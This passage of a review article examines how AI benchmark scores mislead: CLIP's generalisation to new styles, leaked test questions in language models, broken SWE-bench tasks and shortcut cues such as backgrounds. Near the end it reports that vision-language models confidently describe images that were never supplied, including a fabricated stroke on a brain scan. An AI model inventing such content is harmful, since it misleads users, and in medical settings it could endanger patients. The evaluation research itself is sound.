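Radford and colleagues conclude from this that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization". The comparison is a little unfair to CLIP, because the pixel classifier had been trained on MNIST's 60,000 labelled digits and CLIP had not. CLIP also correctly classified nearly nine in ten digits in a style it had hardly ever seen, when guessing would give one in ten. When the team trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features using the same labelled digits, the classifier reached 99.2% accuracy. CLIP's image encoder had therefore separated the digits almost perfectly, and most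 of the errors came from matching them to the right descriptions. The zero-shot result is still poor for such an easy task.

### New combinations of familiar things

A model trained on sketches of cats and photographs of cats and dogs might combine what it has learned to recognise a sketch of a dog, even if it saw no dog sketches in training. Researchers call this compositional generalisation. The 2023 look-alike study left open whether it could explain CLIP's accuracy on sketches. Kempf and colleagues, whose work on mixtures of visual styles is discussed earlier, tested this directly. They trained CLIP models on photographs of every category, varied which other pictures the models saw, and tested each model on sketches of the same group of categories.

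| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other categories among the possible answers | 19.2% |
| Sketches of categories not among the possible answers | 27.1% |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other categories among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of categories not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
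| Other styles, and sketches including the tested categories | 44.3% |

Training on some sketches did not necessarily help the models recognise others. When the training sketches showed cats and the test sketches showed dogs, with "cat" as a possible answer, the models did slightly worse than if they had seen no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the models had wrongly learned that a sketch always shows one of the things they had seen sketched. When the training sketches showed objects that were not possible answers, this rule could not lead to a wrong answer, and accuracy was about 7 to 8 points higher than with no training sketches.

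This helps explain the result of the look-alike experiment. The renditions that remained in that training set could raise accuracy on the test sketches without closely resembling any of them, because a model can learn something about the style from drawings of other things. But the effect is limited, since even the best mixture without sketches of the tested categories scored 7 points lower than the one that included them.

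CLIP does better with new combinations of objects. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) searched two standard collections of captioned photographs for cases where the objects named or shown had each appeared in a model's training data but never all together. They tested whether the model's ten best matches for a caption included the right photograph, or its ten best matches for a photograph included the right caption.

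Finding the photograph was about as easy for new combinations as for familiar ones. Finding the caption was slightly harder. Success depended on how often the model had seen each object separately, which the team summarised with a geometric mean. For two objects with frequencies f₁ and f₂, this is

f_avg = √(f₁ · f₂)

If one object appears a million times and another appears 100 times, the geometric mean of their counts is 10,000, whereas the ordinary average is about 500,000. A rare object therefore lowers the geometric mean sharply, which fits the idea that a model must recognise both objects, so its chance of success is roughly the product of its chances on each. Wiedemer and colleagues infer that CLIP learns to recognise objects separately even though they often appear together in its training images.

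This is good evidence against the view that CLIP can only recall scenes it has already seen. But a photograph containing many objects can easily count as a "new combination". Depending on the training set, 89 to 98% of the photographs in the caption-finding task counted as new, often because the exact list of background objects had never occurred before. The researchers did not check whether pairs of those objects had appeared together. A model might also pick the right photograph by recognising only some of the objects in the caption, without understanding how they relate. The researchers expect harder cases, such as telling which of two objects is red, to be less predictable.

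A more demanding example is RareAct, a dataset of unusual actions such as hammering a phone or drilling an egg. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP beat the best earlier model on it by 10 points, although that model was trained on 100 million narrated clips from instructional videos. However, they do not establish that such scenes were absent from CLIP's training data, and the two models differ in many other ways.

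### Tests further from the training data

Training a new model without the suspect pictures is the cleanest way to find out whether they mattered, but it takes a lot of computing. The 2024 study of renditions used about 8,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, even though its models were small. Other researchers have therefore looked for ways to make the test harder for existing models.

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. They scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet by averaging two measures, one based on the images and one based on the category names. The more distant the dataset, the worse the fine-tuned model did relative to zero-shot CLIP, with a correlation of −0.756. The correlation was −0.608 for the category-name measure alone and only −0.099 for the image measure alone.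 Unfamiliar categories therefore seem to have hurt the fine-tuned model more than unfamiliar-looking images did.

Son and colleagues extend OpenAI's finding about fitting CLIP to ImageNet to a much wider range of tests, but their results are weaker evidence about overlap because they measured distance from ImageNet, not from CLIP's original training data. A dataset can be far from ImageNet and still contain the kinds of images that are common on the web. A poor result on such a dataset after fine-tuning shows that CLIP forgot something it had learned in its original training.

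Their second approach was to make CLIP forget certain styles, which approximates a model that has never seen them but takes less computation than training one. They used DomainNet, a collection of images in styles including photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art. They trained a small added classifier to distinguish CLIP's features for DomainNet images from its features for random noise, and trained CLIP to make the two indistinguishable. Meanwhile, they continued CLIP's ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other abilities. For comparison, they trained another copy of CLIP with only the ordinary training.

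Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5% in the model that had been made to forget, but only to 57.2% in the comparison model. Average accuracy over the 33 datasets fell from 51.1% to 45.5% in the first model and to 49.7% in the second. At first sight, these results confirm that CLIP depends on having seen these styles.

On ImageNet-Sketch, however, the forgetful model scored 30.7% and the comparison model 31.5%. A model that had lost its knowledge of sketches should have done badly on this set too. The procedure also cut accuracy on DomainNet's photographs by about 7 points. It seems to have damaged CLIP's handling of DomainNet in particular and left its general ability to recognise sketches almost intact. The photographs-only models remain much better evidence of how well CLIP handles a style it has not seen.

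Researchers can also keep the same model and test it on invented images that the web is unlikely to contain. Li and colleagues did this with LAION-C, choosing artificial distortions that should be very rare even in a web-sized collection but still test abilities useful for recognising objects. This avoids retraining, but it works only for strange-looking images, because any natural style, such as watercolour, is already online.

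## Leaked test questions in language models

Copies of test images in CLIP's training data did little to raise its test scores, partly because the text beside them often left out the answer. A language model's training data is more likely to include the answers to leaked test questions. People who post competition problems online often post the solutions on the same page, and a model trained on that page learns from both.

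Leaked test questions weaken OpenAI's argument that a model cannot cheat on a benchmark if nobody has fitted it to that benchmark. When a model is trained on most of the public web, the questions and answers can end up in its training data by accident. A zero-shot score then shows only that nobody deliberately trained the model on the benchmark. Early large language models already had this problem. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, flagged test items that shared a run of 13 words with the training text, and disclosed that a bug had left some known overlaps in the training data.

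### Looking for leaks

Matching runs of words works well for finding leaked questions when the leaked text is verbatim and the developer can search the training data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a logic test in which 175 of 450 questions shared a 13-word run with the training text. The developers had drawn the test and the training text from the same pool of questions, which they had not checked because they assumed it was only for testing. Removing the leaked questions changed the scores of different versions of their model by between 0.7 and 22.2 percentage points, and such uneven effects can change which version looks best.

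Most companies keep their training data private, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorisation in the model itself. One common method, Min-K% Prob, uses the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a test question. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens that the model finds very surprising, while memorised text contains fewer. The method therefore averages over only the most surprising tokens:

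score(x) = (1/|M|) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), over the tokens i in M

M is the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. A high score suggests that the model has seen the text before.

Another method uses the order of the questions. This order is usually arbitrary, so a model that assigns a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones was probably trained on the benchmark file. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes this as the most statistically careful test of its kind, but notes that it misses questions that entered the training data one at a time. It also cites work by Magar and Schwartz showing that a model can memorise test items without using them to answer, so evidence of memorisation is not enough to show that a score is inflated.

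Word matching misses paraphrased test questions because they no longer share a long run of words with the originals. Paraphrasing also weakens Min-K% Prob, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures. Translation removes even more of the shared wording. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained models on translated test sets and found that the models' scores on the original tests rose, while existing detectors failed to flag the contamination.

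Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, repeated the idea with Arabic. They fine-tuned four small models on English multiple-choice questions, adding Arabic translations of 0, 10, 50 or 100% of the test questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Accuracy on the English test rose in all four models, by 2.8 to 11.3 points when all the translated questions were included. A newer version of Min-K% Prob was worse than guessing at identifying the exposed questions. A second probe hid one of the wrong answers and checked whether the model would restore it to its original position. This gave strong evidence of exposure for only one of the four models.

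The Arabic questions also gave the models more practice with MMLU-style questions, so some of the gain may have come from that practice instead of recall. At full exposure, there were no unexposed test questions left for comparison. The researchers' own detector, which checks whether a model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French, barely responded to the model with the largest gain.

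Researchers also often reword the test and see whether the score drops. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) urges caution, because rewording changes models' answers from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. Some of what looks like memorisation may just be sensitivity to wording.

### Planting test questions on purpose

Researchers can avoid these uncertainties by adding the test to the training data themselves. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* with MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for which the model must write out a solution. They trained small models from scratch, using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 34 to 344 million parameters. The training data was web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems and their solutions.

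With up to 10 copies of the leaked problems in their training data, the models scored about as badly as clean ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. That is a lot of leaked text, about 140 million tokens, or 2% of what the largest model trained on. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorised the solutions. But the clean models could solve almost none of the problems either, so the experiment can't show whether a model that can already solve some problems would learn something general from leaked solutions.

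The team also measured the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct solution. They fitted it with

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

where C is the computing power spent on training and R is the number of copies. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. It fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.035 with 316. With just one copy, almost every model already had a lower loss than the 3.594 limit for clean training. By this formula, a single leak is worth more than an infinite amount of computing. It is a striking way to put it, but the formula extrapolates from very small models, and with one copy those models still solved almost nothing.

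Reciting a long solution is harder than picking a memorised option in a multiple-choice test, because one wrong token can derail it. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each token right, it would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In practice the model becomes surer as it goes, because it has more of the memorised text to continue from. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token t usually follows

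L_t ≈ E + A · t^(−α)

and derived the chance of reciting a solution of T tokens:

P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − [A / (1 − α)] · (T^(1−α) − 1))

If E is clearly above zero, P shrinks exponentially with length. If E is near zero and α is at most 1, P still falls towards zero, but more slowly. If α is above 1, which happens with many copies, P levels off and the model can recite solutions of any length.

Recitation also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, it always chooses the most likely one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on 10 copies or fewer, but cut those of the most contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400. Schaeffer and colleagues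 call high temperature a "truth serum". That may be too hopeful for current models, since the study did not test a model that could solve the problems by reasoning, and such a model might also lose accuracy at high temperatures.

Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test but raised it for models that had seen more. The contaminated models still learned from this training, since their loss on altered problems fell in 14 of 17 conditions, but they also forgot the memorised solutions. If a model's test score falls after relevant training, it may be because the model is forgetting leaked solutions.

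Leaks also matter in much larger models. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, inserted sentences from a 2023 translation test into the training text of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They first removed about 10% of their test examples because these were already in the public training data. When the models saw each sentence together with its translation, their scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, rose by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger. Some of this could have been real improvement, since the planted sentences are also good practice in translating, but the average improvement was up to 26 points smaller on the 2024 edition of the test, which the team had not planted.

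Adding only the original sentences or only the translations to the training data had little consistent effect, so leaking questions or answers alone seems to do much less harm than leaking both. Keeping questions and answers in separate files gives only partial protection, however, because models trained on both in different places still gained more than models trained only on the translations. Scores were not inflated for three languages that were almost absent from the rest of the training data, even after 100 copies. A model apparently needs some ability in a language before leaked test data can raise its score in that language.

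### How leaks fade

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, studied how much test questions leaked early in training still affect a model's score after it has trained on a lot of other text. They mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training text and held others back for comparison. In the first experiments, the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best performance from a given amount of computation. A model with 1.6 billion parameters correctly answered 52% of the held-back questions, 68% of those that appeared four times in its training text and 95% of those that appeared 144 times.

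More training text shrank the effect. For a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies of each test question raised the score by 18 points at twice the standard amount of training text, but made no measurable difference at 15 times the standard amount. In another run, the team put all the copies in one stretch of training and then continued with fresh text. After five more standard amounts of text, even the questions that had appeared 144 times gave no advantage. When the team kept repeating the same 100 million tokens instead of adding fresh text, part of the effect remained.

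The same thing happened in OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Inserting four copies of four benchmarks partway through its training raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, although a gain of about 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, which shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at each step. What the model learned at step t₁ is still present at step t₂ only in the proportion

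w = Π (1 − γᵢ · λ), over the steps i after t₁ up to t₂

where γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ sets the strength of the decay. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this formula predicts, so the team used it as a cautious guide for models too expensive to retrain. By this estimate, the finished OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Meta's Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

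Forgetting may also explain part of the difference between the two translation models. Both trained on 325 billion tokens, which is about 325 per parameter for the smaller model but only 41 for the larger. The larger model had more room to memorise and less fresh text per parameter to overwrite what it had memorised. Kocyigit and colleagues attribute its greater inflation to size, but their design cannot separate the effect of size from that of forgetting.

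The smaller model still gained several points from the leaked questions after training on 16 times the standard amount of data, so a long training run does not completely remove their effect. Both teams found that copies scattered throughout training had the strongest lasting effect, and developers scatter copies this way when they shuffle their data. Forgetting also doesn't help much with a leak near the end of training. Developers usually finish with post-training on smaller sets of worked examples and tasks, and little new text follows that could make the model forget what leaked.

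### The same question in other words

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a later open model, for semantic duplicates of test items. They count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, one test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain a different program that does the same job.

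The team converted all of the post-training data, and a random 1% of the earlier training text, into lists of numbers that represent meaning. They compared these with the benchmark items by cosine similarity, as CLIP does with pictures and captions. They then used a language model to classify the closest matches as real duplicates or not, and checked its accuracy on 190 pairs they had labelled themselves. The model wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates but missed many real duplicates, so the team's duplicate counts are probably too low.

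They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they tested from CodeForces, a programming contest site. They then ran published filters on the duplicate pairs, including those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Olmo's developers had used. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. They also found that at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles on which Olmo's developers had reported scores, was in the post-training data word for word. The developers have since fixed this.

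To measure the effect, the team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. For MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, the related benchmark was a set of detective puzzles. For MBPP, it was HumanEval, another set of programming tasks.

| Training | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
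| MuSR: none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| MBPP: none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on puzzles whose duplicates it had never seen, so recall cannot explain that improvement. It had learned how to do MuSR puzzles, but apparently not detective puzzles in general. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. Training on texts that were merely similar to the MuSR puzzles made almost no difference. The gains on MuSR closely resemble those OpenAI got by fitting a classifier to ImageNet, which helped on new photographs from the same kind of source and hardly anywhere else.

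The results for the other benchmarks are less consistent. On ZebraLogic, exact copies helped both halves, but semantic duplicates did not, and one heavily altered kind of duplicate lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. On MBPP, exact copies mostly taught the model the copied exercises, whereas semantic duplicates raised the score on HumanEval by almost 12 points.

The team then tested a more realistic rate of duplication. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples in the Olmo data duplicate any given MBPP exercise, so they included duplicates of half the MuSR puzzles at the same rate in a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than versions fine-tuned without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the version without duplicates got worse during training. The rate was also estimated for MBPP,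 which is full of textbook exercises that programmers write again and again, while the Olmo data that the team searched contained no duplicates of MuSR.

Whether this is cheating depends on what the score is for. A programmer who has flattened many lists is not cheating by flattening another, and the HumanEval result suggests that the model had learned some programming. The argument that the MuSR gain is shallow is weaker than it looks, because Olmo 3 does little better than guessing on the detective puzzles. A model that fails almost all of a test may improve considerably at the underlying skill before its score rises.

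Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that developers may just want the training data to cover every common task, in which case it hardly matters how far a model generalises beyond those tasks. They reply that developers should then state that aim. This seems right, because people often use benchmark scores as evidence that a model can solve problems few people have solved before. A high MBPP score is poor evidence of that, though it is good evidence that a model can write routine Python functions.

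### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Leakage became a practical problem for AI companies themselves with SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of a problem, and must change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers screened a larger collection for faulty tasks.

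OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, citing leakage and faulty grading in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The benchmark's tasks come from public software projects, and the fixes are public too. To test what models had memorised, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three others, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so a separate model checked that it had not revealed them. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's identification number, produced the exact change to a rule for valid usernames.

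Some of this recall is weaker evidence that the models saw the benchmark than it seems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word, but the comment was in the old code that the fix deleted, and any model taking the test could read that code. The username rule is in later versions of the software, so a model could have learned it without seeing the benchmark. The source of an answer doesn't affect the score, however.

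Faulty grading, unlike leaked questions, lowers scores. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for. The 138 problems were the hardest, so the rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the faulty ones make up about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. The research group Epoch AI, whose page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%.

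Leaks raise scores and over-strict tests lower them, but these effects don't simply cancel out, because over-strict tests make a leak more valuable. A model trained on the later code can supply the function name that the tests require, while an equally good programmer who hasn't seen that code fails. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible from their descriptions. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the description did not spell out, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

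OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark rather than better programming. Its evidence shows that leakage helped on some tasks, but OpenAI gives no estimate of how many points it added. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for its predecessor. *Overview*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on the model, says that the gain remained after strict filtering for memorised solutions. Yet a model with that score must have passed at least 50 of the 82 or so tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had found faulty. It may have guessed the missing details correctly, or learned them from later versions of the software without reproducing any code that a filter would catch.

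A model can also look up an answer during the test, so Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder leaks there. But in July 2026, after the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that neither audit included a list of the faulty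 tasks, so outsiders cannot exclude those tasks and recalculate the scores.

This time some of the faults could raise scores. Besides overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading instructions, the reviewers found tests that checked too little, so an unfinished solution could pass. The engineers put 9.4% of all tasks in this group, and the agent-led review put 4.1% there. If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model passes 80.3% of all tasks, it must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests can account for many of those passes. The others may come from good guesses or leaked knowledge, and the total score is the same either way.

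## Shortcut features that earn correct answers

A model can use shortcut features to do well on questions it has never seen. Zero-shot testing does not prevent this, as Radford and colleagues warn in a footnote to the CLIP paper.

### Camels on sand

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of camels and cows, with 90% of the camels on sand and 90% of the cows on grass. A program that labels any animal on sand a camel and any other animal a cow is right 90% of the time. It will score about 90% again on new pictures from the same source, so a held-out test set does not reveal the shortcut. At a zoo where both animals stand on sand half the time, the program is right 50% of the time. If the backgrounds are swapped, so that 90% of the camels are on grass and 90% of the cows are on sand, it is right 10% of the time.

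A model that also uses the animal's shape has a milder form of the same problem. Sand is nine times as common behind camels as behind cows. If shape and background are otherwise unrelated, the most accurate rule for a picture with sand in it is

odds of camel = (odds from the animal's shape) × 9

If a cow's shape favours "cow" by 5 to 1 but the sand behind it favours "camel" by 9 to 1, the combined odds are 9 to 5 for "camel", and the model gets it wrong. Training still reinforces this way of combining the two cues, because no other way makes fewer mistakes on this dataset. If the shape had favoured "cow" by 100 to 1, the sand would not have changed the answer, so backgrounds matter most for animals that are hard to tell apart.

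*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, popularised the name "shortcut learning" for this. Backgrounds are only one kind of shortcut, and texture is another. In an earlier experiment, Geirhos and other colleagues made pictures with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by the skin, while people went by the outline. Outline and texture match in ordinary photographs, so training had not discouraged the networks from relying on texture.

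Removing every training picture that copies or closely resembles a test picture cannot fix this. Most of the remaining camels will still stand on sand, because that is where people photograph them. The factor of nine comes from the whole distribution, so new test pictures would have it too. More data from the same source only lets the model estimate that factor more precisely.

Zero-shot testing helps against patterns peculiar to one dataset. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found that classifying pictures by CLIP's text descriptions was less prone to such patterns than training a linear classifier on its image features. Classifiers they trained to recognise skin lesions came to rely on background features, much as fitting CLIP to ImageNet may have taught it cues that did not carry over to sketches. But zero-shot testing does not help against patterns found across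 the web, such as camels pictured on sand.

### Animals in unusual places

*Waterbirds* is a set of composite pictures that show the same birds on different backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of water birds on water but only 70.1% on land. It correctly classified 99.1% of land birds on land and 90.5% on water. Since the birds are the same, the background must account for the difference.

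In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for the same weakness in unedited photographs. They collected 300 to 800 recent pictures of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. Each animal's photographs with the highest-accuracy background became its common group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became its uncommon group. The resulting test set, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 common and 5,926 uncommon photographs of 45 animals.

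That CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. Its accuracy on vultures fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. The table compares the model with other CLIP models and with ordinary ImageNet models.

| Model | Training data | Common | Uncommon | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M (chose the groups) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's collection | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
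| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, filtered web data | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4% | 56.1% | 17.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. Part of the difference arises because less accurate models tend to lose more accuracy. VGG-11, an old ImageNet network, matches OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 on the common photographs and loses about as much on the uncommon ones. Among stronger models, however, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 is about equal to OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 on the common photographs but 4.7 points ahead on the uncommon ones. The team reports reaching the same conclusion when it measures effective robustness.

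However, CounterAnimal used a CLIP model to select its groups, just as ImageNet-A used a ResNet-50 to select its pictures. A test built from one model's failures will probably be harder for similar models. This choice was deliberate, because the aim was to find CLIP's own shortcuts, but it makes CounterAnimal a poor test of which kind of training protects better against misleading backgrounds in general. CounterAnimal does show that CLIP's large lead on sketches and renditions does not extend to every natural shift.

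More data alone barely reduced the drop. For CLIP ViT-B/16, it fell from 20.9 points with LAION-400M to 20.0 with a LAION set of two billion images. With a set of similar size that was strictly filtered for quality, it fell to 14.4. Larger models also did better.

The team gives a mathematical reason to expect CLIP to learn such cues. In its simplified model, each picture has one feature that comes from the object and one from the background, and in training the background feature almost always agrees with the label. Suppose the object feature has strength 1 and variance σ², and the background feature has strength μ. If

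μ ≥ (σ² + 2) / 2

then, under the theorem's other assumptions, CLIP misclassifies at least about half of the pictures whose background points to the wrong class. Learning to match pictures with captions does not by itself teach a model which part of the picture the caption describes. The team also fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which each of nine kinds of object appeared on its own background colour 80% of the time. The result was no more robust than an ordinary classifier, even when the captions named the colour.

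### How much of the drop comes from the background

CounterAnimal's two groups differ in more than background. A vulture against the sky is usually flying, for example, while one in a tree is perched.

The background seems to cause only part of the drop, because hiding it narrows the gap without closing it. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut out the animal, enlarged it and put it on a grey background. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, this shrank the gap between common and uncommon photographs from 15.0 points to 8.5. They infer that the common photographs are simply easier, by about 8 to 10 points. The same treatment raised CLIP's accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds from 83.6% to 96.0%, so it does remove the background's influence where that is the main problem.

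The gap also shrank with AlphaCLIP, a variant that accepts a mask marking the object, but only from 17.0 points to 15.2. AlphaCLIP still receives the whole picture, so the background can affect its answer. The 8.5 figure is the better estimate, though enlarging the animal may account for some of the improvement.

Google's newer SigLIP 2 model has a much smaller gap. In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) found that it scored 95.5% on the common photographs and 89.4% on the uncommon ones. The gap barely changed when they cropped the photographs to a box around the animal, with scores of 94.2% and 88.4%. The box still includes some background, and their detector had trouble with some animals, such as thin spiders.

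Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined individual errors. They divided each picture into regions, hid each region from CLIP's attention in turn, and measured how much the picture's match with CLIP's chosen label weakened. They counted an error as background-driven if the regions that mattered most lay mainly outside the animal. A CLIP ViT-B/16 got 32.1% of the common photographs wrong and 46.6% of the uncommon ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. By these figures, the background explains about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the two sets. About 60% of the errors were confusions between similar animals, such as calling a jaguar a cheetah.

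This estimate is probably too low. When animals look similar, the background can change CLIP's choice, as with the cow on the beach. CLIP may rely mostly on the jaguar's coat and still choose "cheetah" because of the grass, and the method would count the error as a confusion between species.

Agarwal and colleagues also built a more controlled test, COVAR. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 categories and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, but it hardly changed for some categories and fell by more than 50 points for others. Some of the loss may come from the editing, which can also alter the object.

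Other changes did even more harm. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 classified 52.2% of the pictures with new backgrounds correctly, but only 26.1% when the viewpoint also changed and 25.0% when the object's size also changed. Changing the size also raised the share of background-driven errors from 15.6% to 33.9%, presumably because a small object provides less evidence of what it is.

CLIP clearly uses backgrounds, but by these measurements they explain less than half of its drop on CounterAnimal. *SwordBench* (2026) still presents that drop as evidence of reliance on the background and does not mention the other causes. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses the CounterAnimal photographs for a sharper test. It trains classifiers to distinguish similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, with each animal always on its own background, then tests them with the backgrounds swapped. A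 classifier that relies only on the background would get every swapped picture wrong.

### When a background is real evidence

Janouskova and colleagues object to calling every link between an object and its background "spurious". Many mushrooms grow only in certain places, and people consider this when identifying them. When the team gave a mushroom classifier the recorded habitat as well as the photograph, its accuracy rose from 43.5% to 47.3%.

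They also tested a dog classifier on Spawrious, a set of artificial pictures in which each breed has its own background in training and a different one in the test. Its accuracy was 99.9% on pictures with the training backgrounds and 43.2% on the test. A classifier trained on the dogs alone got 91.3%.

A cue is legitimate if it stays reliable where people will use the model, which an ordinary test set cannot show. The mushroom and dog classifiers both used the surroundings, but a mushroom's habitat is just as informative in other forests, while the dogs' backgrounds were an accident of the dataset. In the camel example, the factor of nine is appropriate for photographs taken in a desert but not for those taken at a zoo.

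Even a reliable cue can make a test invalid if it lets a model answer correctly without using the ability the test is supposed to measure. This has become a serious problem for vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures.

### Answering without the picture

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran six benchmarks of questions about pictures or videos on four leading models from 2025, once normally and once with the images removed. They did not tell the models that anything was missing. For each model and benchmark, they calculated

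mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

Each of the four models averaged between 70 and 80%. In a separate test of 200 questions about missing images, the models confidently described the nonexistent images more than 60% of the time on average. One model reported a stroke on a brain scan nobody had supplied, which could be dangerous if a hospital's upload failed.

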